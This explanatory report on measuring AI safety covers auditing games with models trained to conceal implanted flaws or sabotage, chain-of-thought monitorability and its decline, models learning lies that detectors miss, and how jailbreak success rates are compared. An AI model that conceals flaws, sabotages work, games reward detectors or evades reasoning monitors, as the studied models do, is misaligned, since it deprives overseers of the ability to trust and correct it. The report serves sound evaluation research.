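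Sanchez and Yu did not grade sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. For the retailer, a tier 5 test could start with an explanation of why the assistant misreports failed refunds. The testers would use the explanation to predict which of next month's new error messages will lead to false claims, record their predictions in advance, and compare them with the refund log.

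## Whether internal tools help auditors find hidden flaws

The retailer's testers already know that their assistant misreports failed refunds, but an auditor often starts without any particular suspicion. Researchers use auditing games to measure whether a tool helps in that position. One team hides a flaw in a model, and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates with a given set of tools. The value of a tool is the gain over working without it:

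value of a tool = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Suppose the retailer's developers train a copy of the assistant to make false refund claims only to customers with a purchase history. Investigators who can only chat with the copy find the flaw in 6 of 20 attempts, and others who also have a sparse autoencoder find it in 11 of 20. The observed gain is 25 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −5 to 55 points, so a useful auditing game needs many more attempts.

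### The 2025 game and its replay

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic gave to four teams of researchers. The game's developers had trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to measure how much any single tool helps, and nobody can play again once they know the answer.

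Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by replacing the people with language model agents, which can start afresh as often as necessary. An agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability succeeded in 13% of its attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which the agent then confirmed by testing the model.

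Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to winning the auditing game. However, it had also used this game to develop the agents. The game has only one target model, so repeated runs would cover only one hidden objective and one way of implanting it.

A second game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), also suggested that auditors need internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the game's investigators could not identify deliberately underperforming models from inputs and outputs alone.

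### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench uses 56 target models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model had shown it.

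Before any further training, many of the models admitted their implanted behaviour when asked. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. To teach concealment, the researchers told a version of Claude to act as if it had the behaviour and to hide it, then gave it prompts designed to extract confessions. They trained the AuditBench models on Claude's replies with the confessions removed. A stronger form of this training also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training concealment produced 56 models.

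The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results. The "helper" is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

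| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The investigator writes instructions and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | The target continues raw text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | The target continues a reply whose first words the helper chose | 51.6% |
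| The same three without the helper | The investigator writes the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool pushes the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Each percentage is based on 896 runs, but runs on the same behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A difference of a point or two between tools is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

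The study tested five internal tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on demonstrations with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for demonstration-trained ones. The average gain across all four groups was roughly zero, largely because honesty steering pulled it down. The other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average.

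How developers trained the target mattered at least as much as the tools. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets (trained on documents, with weaker concealment) and 22.2% for the hardest (trained on demonstrations, with stronger concealment). In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

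### Why the black-box tools did best

The leading tool, text completion, asks a model to continue raw text. It may owe much of its success to how the researchers implanted the flaws, because continuing raw text is a good way to make a model repeat documents it was trained on. With the helper, text completion succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models, but its overall average of 58.0% implies only about 31% on demonstration-trained ones. Flaws that arise naturally may not come with thousands of training documents that describe them.

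The comparison's design also favored the black-box tools. The helper could take a hint from the investigator and try a hundred new inputs, while the sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens only returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts. An investigator who became suspicious halfway through a conversation could not use them to examine that conversation. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing an active search with a fixed report. A fairer test would let the investigator choose where to read the activations.

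Even useful evidence often failed to help investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes. First, investigators neglected good tools. When they worked without the helper, they never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, some tools distracted them. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, which investigators wasted time pursuing. Third, investigators struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

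Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a better investigator might close some of this gap. But in the CHIVE experiments, much stronger models also gained nothing from similar tools when predicting natural behaviour.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs. Adding the sparse autoencoder raised the count to 8 by drawing attention to features about AI governance. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and prefilling with the helper raised it to 15. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the gains may be overstated. No internal tool helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with the helper exposed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the model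 wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Games that include sound models

AuditBench cannot measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted flaw and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. In practice, a false alarm could delay a good model for months.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who normally reviews such audits had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin flips. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

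On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged scores and summarised results over thousands of conversations. Even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones, so the averages looked similar. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

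This audit used no internal tools, so its results are a baseline that such tools would have to beat. The test was easy in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. One model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

### Describing how fine-tuning changed a model

An auditor who has both the original model and a fine-tuned version can look for what changed. One approach is to attach a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, and train it so that the fine-tuned model describes the change when asked questions such as "How did your behavior change after finetuning?" In earlier studies, researchers planted a behaviour in a model and then trained the model to report it.

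Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, and gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored compliance from 1 to 5. The change in a category was:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

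A positive shift means fine-tuning made the model more willing to help with such requests. The retailer might worry about this kind of side effect after training a model on its customer conversations.

The researchers trained adapters on some models and categories and tested them on others. The adapter had to classify whether the fine-tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table compares its accuracy with that of a probe on the same model's activations and that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the training data.

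| Test | Qwen3-14B: adapter | Probe | Constant answer | Gemma3-12B: adapter | Probe | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9% | 64.8% | 43.7% | 61.2% | 64.7% | 45.0% |
| New models, new categories | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

The last row is the closest to a real audit. For Gemma, the adapter was less than a point better than the constant answer. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so even the eight-point gain for Qwen is uncertain.

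Unlike an ordinary probe, the adapter can also write a report of a few hundred words. Another language model rated these reports higher than those the fine-tuned models wrote without the adapter, but it judged them against references that were also written by a language model. Yoshida and colleagues suggest using such self-reports as a first check that takes few resources, before full safety tests. At these accuracies, a reassuring report would not justify skipping the tests.

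### How readily a model relearns a behaviour

Another method measures how easily further training brings a suspected behaviour out. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, but let only a small fraction of the trainable weights change. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, these small changes may be enough to make it appear everywhere. A model without it has more to learn. The measure is:

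R = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

Suppose the retailer trains its assistant on examples of false refund claims. If the assistant scores 48 after limited training and 80 after full training, R is 48/80, or 0.6. If a comparable model without the flaw scores 4 and 80, its R is 0.05, and the retailer has reason to investigate the assistant.

The researchers made five models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five matching control models always behaved well. The researchers could not distinguish the flawed models from the controls using ten attacks meant to draw out the hidden behaviours. But when they let 5% of the weights change, each flawed model showed its behaviour more strongly than its control did. This partly gets around the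 problem of the retailer's assistants A and B, which pass the same tests, because the auditor no longer relies only on the unaltered model's behaviour.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. These models had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger concealment training, the combination that made AuditBench's Llama models hardest to audit. However, the researchers had picked models that showed their behaviours clearly. The original Qwen had also received no comparable fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the seven models' earlier training on the same topics.

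An auditor also has to choose how many weights to train. With too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour. The best range varied between behaviours, and one flawed model, trained to leave tasks unfinished, learned its own behaviour poorly when 5% of its weights were trained. A positive result does not show what triggers the behaviour, and the auditor must already suspect the behaviour to test for it. Kane and colleagues do not establish false positive or false negative rates, so a low R cannot yet rule out the behaviour.

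### Planted flaws and natural ones

The main objection to auditing games is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. If so, AuditBench should overstate how much internal tools help, yet their average gain on the benchmark was about zero.

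Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained to deny their flaws, whereas a natural flaw may be in plain view. Some models in an early version of AuditBench had a natural flaw in which they sometimes finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message as well. An automated search for unplanned behaviour found this in 2,240 of 11,060 audit transcripts, without needing internal evidence. All but five of the 2,240 involved models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the flaw to their training data, where an average of 11.2% of the pairs used a user's message as the correct reply. They fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the rate fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

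The best argument for planting flaws is that researchers can then count how many an audit misses. Nobody knows how many natural flaws a released model has, so nobody can calculate what share an auditor found. Planting flaws in several ways also shows which results depend on the planting method, as AuditBench did for text completion.

Researchers can check a tool on natural flaws that other methods have already found, as Kane and colleagues did with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search through large numbers of prompts had found some that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. Gemma3-27b-it, which sometimes expresses apparent distress in long conversations, also learned to do so with fewer trainable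 weights than two other models needed. These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which flaws the models had. A more persuasive test would be to rank many behaviours in a new model by R, then have another team that hasn't seen the ranking search for prompts that trigger them.

Anthropic's suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to discovering a flaw in a released model through internal evidence, and Gurnee and colleagues' later test with the Jacobian lens supported its result. But the model's developer ran both experiments, and both measured misbehaviour in an altered model. Independent confirmation would require evidence that the unaltered model also behaves worse when it takes a situation to be real.

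## Written reasoning as a marker, and the effect of training against markers

Auditors can read a chain of thought without a sparse autoencoder, because the model writes it in ordinary language. Its value as a marker depends on two separate properties. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict something about the model's behaviour, such as whether a refund claim is false.

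Suppose the retailer's assistant writes, "The refund failed, but this customer is upset, so I will confirm it." If the assistant would have told a calm customer the same thing, its stated reason is wrong and the reasoning is unfaithful. An employee who read the line would still catch the false confirmation. Conversely, an accurate account of a long calculation can be too technical for the reader to spot the mistake in it.

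Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use two studies in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* to show that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. In the first study, models judged whether code had security flaws. Removing a direction linked to one reasoning step changed DeepSeek-14B's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the step contributed to the answer. But a jury of three language models could not assess the reasoning, even when given the correct answer. The jury matched the human verdict in 42% of cases, whereas always giving the most common verdict would have matched it in 53%.

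In the second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a misleading hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success therefore did not show that the reasoning was faithful. It did not even show that the monitor needed the reasoning, because a rule that used only the final answer did equally well.

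### The hint test

The usual test of faithfulness adds a cue to a question, then checks whether the cue changes the answer and whether this effect appears in the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the cue "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option that the model had not chosen.

Suppose the retailer asks its assistant which of four plans covers a cracked screen. The assistant picks plan B in 20 of 100 runs. When the testers add that a senior manager thinks the answer is B, it picks B in 60 of 100. It would probably have picked B about 20 times without the hint, so the hint accounts for at least 40 of the 60 answers. In its written reasoning, the assistant cites the manager's opinion as a reason for only 15 of the 60 answers.

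OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned counts like these into a score. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, derive it in two steps:

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

score = min(1, share of cued answers that credit the cue / R)

Here p_with and p_without are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue. For the retailer, R is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 0.67, and the score is 0.25/0.67, or about 0.38. R is a minimum because the cue may also have influenced some of the other 20 answers. The test can't show which individual answers the cue changed, so the score describes only the set of responses as a whole.

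The result depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Averaging the two rates would understate how useful the model's written reasoning is to a monitor that only needs to catch harmful hints.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning, so searching for mentions of the hint is a poor test of faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead edited the reasoning itself, by inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a mistake halfway through makes no difference, the answer probably did not depend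 on that step. Models relied on their written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

### How monitorability is scored

Guan and colleagues' tests have a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first model did. The tests come in three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** ask whether a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** ask which steps the model took, on problems with few valid solutions. For example, a mathematics problem may require a particular theorem.
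- **Outcome tests** ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The main metric is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose the retailer's assistant makes 50 false refund claims and 150 true ones, and a monitor reads only its reasoning. If the monitor flags 40 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones, its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and g-mean² is their product, 0.72. A monitor that flagged every claim would score zero, and one that flagged half the claims at random would score about 0.25.

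For intervention tests, the score from the hint example takes the place of the true positive rate. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that Guan and colleagues combine this score with the geometric mean of two measures of how well the monitor avoids false alarms. Bürger and colleagues leave out the false-alarm measures because their experiments cannot reliably show that a factor had no influence. They acknowledge that a model could therefore get a perfect score by claiming that everything influenced it.

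Longer reasoning generally scores higher, and monitors that read the reasoning do substantially better than monitors that see only actions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which scores were lower when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the earlier steps.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of their tasks, but they did not measure monitorability, and their models are now three years old. Training can apparently raise or lower the monitorability score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked g-mean² during reinforcement learning and presents monitorability as a by-product of training on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra was less encouraging.

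### Reasoning that a model needs but does not fully report

One explanation for missing cues is that a model works out an easy answer internally and then writes a justification for it. If so, monitoring should become reliable on problems the model can't solve without writing. Bürger and colleagues tested this prediction on difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions. They included only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought.

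The model's written reasoning still left out important influences. The patient's sex affected at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a clinical note about the hormone thyroxine affected at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never cited either one as a factor.

The researchers tested whether the model needed its reasoning only for other parts of the diagnosis and took account of the patient's sex at the end. They let the model reason without the information and added it just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note, so most of the influence must have entered during the reasoning.

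The tasks were harmless, and the largest of the four models tested had 31 billion weights. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring will work when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps of dedicated reasoning. A plan to sabotage a large codebase might require that much reasoning, while a slight bias against certain customers probably would not.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and was given different amounts of information:

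| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower scores at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher scores |
| Everything | Lower scores at most lengths of output |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often omitted or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often. When OpenAI compared only long chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two. At medium effort, however, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, so this result is little help for monitoring Astra at that setting.

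In one of the two remaining tests, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's reasoning gave seemingly independent reasons for those answers. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, which partly explains why monitors that saw only actions and outputs scored higher.

Some of the differences between the models came from faults in the tests. Sol's lower score in one comparison came mostly from two cases where the monitor misread the order of events or misjudged what counted as a violation. Small differences on individual tests therefore deserve little weight.

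Astra could also control its reasoning much better than Sol or GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told the models how to reason, such as by using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to hide things in it, but the two abilities need not go together. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the test. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to.

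The cause is unclear. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and quite confident that a change in architecture was not responsible.

OpenAI released Astra partly because it respected safety restrictions more often than Sol in other tests. The fall in monitorability makes some of that evidence harder to interpret. In the simulated coding tasks, for example, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol, but part of that difference may be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

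Later disclosures suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. The companies use different tests, mostly private, so outsiders can't tell which model's monitorability declined most.

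Davies and Bearman propose that every developer report five indicators, one for each condition that monitoring depends on:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The model has to write out complex reasoning | Outside experts' access to the raw reasoning and details of the architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score |
| The reasoning is faithful | Scores on a varied set of faithfulness tests |
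| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| Reasoning adds to what actions reveal | The monitor's improvement when it can read the reasoning |

At least one of the three leading developers has reported each indicator, but none has reported all five.

### Goodhart's law

A developer could respond to a poor result on a marker by training the model until the result improves. Goodhart's law is a warning about this: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

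Choosing between models can cause the problem even without training. Suppose the retailer has ten versions of its assistant, and every one makes false claims in 2% of conversations. It tests each version on 300 conversations and deploys the one with the fewest failures. That version has about an 80% chance of showing three failures or fewer, an observed rate of 1% or less. The marker would then have fallen by at least half, but customers would be misled as often as before.

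Training can produce a bigger gap. Suppose the assistant lies about 100 of 1,000 failed refunds, a detector catches 80 of the lies, and the retailer penalises the assistant for each one caught. The invented figures below show two possible results.

| | Lies | Lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 |
| After training that made the assistant honest | 10 | 8 |
| After training that taught it lies the detector misses | 100 | 8 |

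The marker improves by 90% in both cases. Retesting the detector on the original 100 lies would not help, because it would still catch 80 of them.

Training against a marker often improves the real property at first. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a fixed scoring model stood in for human judgment. As a model trained against an imitation of that scorer moved further from its starting point, its score from the original scorer rose and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that the proxy tracks quality on the kinds of output seen early in training but becomes unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

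If a marker is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the highest scores will come mostly from those errors and not from good behaviour. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it makes the real outcome worse.

### Training with reasoning monitors and lie detectors

Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised models during training for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, the reasoning changed in a way that avoided triggering the monitor. A later study, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), trained coding models against several monitors. By the end, the monitors' readings were low for every model, but some models still mixed cheating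 with other behaviour while others did almost nothing but cheat.

Cundy and Gleave's experiments show that training with a lie detector can sometimes make a model more honest. They used about 65,000 examples in which a model could either answer a question truthfully or contradict information in its instructions. A detector trained on 5% of the examples used the model's activations to flag likely lies for careful review. They simulated human preferences by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

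If a model lied indiscriminately and the detector caught a share d of its lies, its average reward would be:

2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

This exceeds the reward of 1 for honesty only if d is below one-third. Yet models trained with a method called GRPO lied more than 85% of the time once the detection rate fell below about 75%. At most of those rates, lying indiscriminately would have earned less reward than honesty, so the models had probably learned which lies would go undetected.

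Honesty improved under three conditions:

- **A sensitive detector.** With a detection rate of 95%, a model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers. With a rate of 57%, another lied in 93%.
- **Less exploration.** GRPO has a model try out its own answers and learn from their scores. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.
- **A stronger pull towards the starting model.** A penalty for moving away from a reference model brought lying down towards zero when the detection rate was about 70%. At about 90%, it made much less difference.

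These results come from a single dataset and from Llama models with at most 8 billion weights. Cundy and Gleave also point out that developers now use weaker penalties for moving away from the reference model when they train reasoning models. The detector read the original model's activations, so the experiment can't show what would happen if training could also alter the activations the detector relies on.

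### Keeping markers informative

One remedy is to keep some markers out of training. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a separate judge, GPT-4o, identified lies that the detector missed. GPT-4o had helped write the training examples, but its verdicts on the models' answers were not used in training, and they agreed with human labels 91% of the time. However, the lies were easy to verify because each contradicted the model's instructions. A held-out judge would be less useful for claims it could not check.

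The original detector also scored many of the new lies above true answers, though below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but raised more false alarms.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies the idea to training meant to make reasoning more informative. It evaluates models on 192 coding problems kept out of training, using a fixed monitor and a full set of software tests to identify solutions that cheat. Some training settings helped the monitor catch more cheating but also produced substantially more false alarms, which the detection rate alone would not show.

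Selection can still affect a marker that is kept out of training. If the retailer retrained its assistant ten times and released whichever version did best on the held-out marker, it would repeat the mistake in the ten-version example. It could avoid this by choosing a version with one marker, then using a second marker, only once, to estimate how often that version fails.

A second remedy is to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, so that training does not directly reward reasoning that merely looks good. Baker and colleagues' results support this approach, but Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI believes it had applied no significant pressure of this kind. The policy may still have helped. Measuring its effect would require a version of Astra trained without it, and OpenAI has not reported one.

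Developers can also write new tests. OpenAI introduced a harder set of safety prompts after models scored almost perfectly on the old ones, and it has identified which of Astra's alignment tests it built after training the model. These later tests cannot have influenced its training, although they may resemble tests that did.

Choosing a test's prompts by how earlier models performed on them can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI built its harder set from cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers build a new test from the first model's failures, the first model will fail all of it and the second only about 5%, although neither is safer. A fairer test would use fresh prompts, chosen without regard to which model fails them.

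The evidence for renewing tests is mostly that old ones saturate, which does not show that new ones predict behaviour better. The retailer could check whether they do by running its old staged conversations and a new set on the same assistant, then seeing which result was closer to the next month's refund log.

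## Measuring security against attack and tampering

A refund log records how the retailer's assistant treats ordinary customers, but not how it would cope with a fraudster who hasn't found it yet. To estimate that in advance with security markers, testers need to specify the attacker's goal, access and resources. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can only send messages, and may give up after ten minutes. An organised gang with the same goal might keep trying for weeks. A contractor who fine-tunes the assistant can change its weights, so an assistant that resists every dishonest customer may still have no defence against the contractor.

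An attack success rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule and the budget, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, and enrolling more patients would not fix the problem.

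Attack studies have made a similar mistake by comparing methods that were given different numbers of attempts. One study reported an 89% success rate against Llama 2 13B for its own method and 31% for a rival method. But it sampled 392 responses to each request for its own method and picked the most promising, while it sampled only one for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly forbidden requests, undisguised, to the smaller Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response was counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods, though the two studies used different judges.

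The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose testers send the same 100 forbidden requests to two models. Model X always complies with 10 of them and never with the other 90. Model Y has a 2% chance of complying with any of them on each attempt. If a request succeeds with probability p per attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in K attempts is:

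1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Attempts per request | Model X's attack success rate | Model Y's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 10% | 64% |

Model Y looks five times safer than Model X after one attempt, but Model X looks more than six times safer after 50. Both results are correct, so the choice depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Model Y is better if the retailer can lock out anyone who makes three forbidden requests, but Model X is better if attackers can keep opening new accounts. Model X is also easier to fix because it always fails on the same ten requests.

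Testers can avoid the problem by reporting the rate for a range of budgets. OpenAI does this in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, where the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attackers in this test adapt to the model's replies, but OpenAI also uses fixed sets of attacks. One set was designed to beat earlier models, so it can favour newer ones, as OpenAI's harder safety prompts can. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and Sol 59%, and a buyer should therefore ask which models the attackers had practised on.

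### Bad requests and uneven judges

Even with equal budgets, an attack success rate can be invalid if the requests are harmless. One of the 160 requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The study they come from had concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable to requests about political activities, with success rates above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that answering would clearly have broken it in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

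The judge that scores the responses can also distort a comparison. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be:

measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

In one of the paper's examples, two models each comply with half of all forbidden requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured compliance rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60% and makes the second model look much worse than the first, even though they are equally safe.

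Testers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. For the second model, (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) gives the true rate of 0.5. But they have to measure those error rates separately for each model, by comparing the judge's verdicts with reliable labels. In one study that the paper cites, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A judge based on fixed rules scored attacks on Claude Haiku at 24% and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40%, while a ChatGPT judge scored them at 64% and 36%.

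Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that many published claims about relative safety lack support. As Kaur points out, this conclusion is qualitative and does not give the weight of evidence that a likelihood ratio would.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Another measure is how much work it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI has found one for every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail marker would give them all the same result. But for two leading systems released six months apart, the experts needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. They used a publicly known weakness to break the first and had to develop a new attack for the second.

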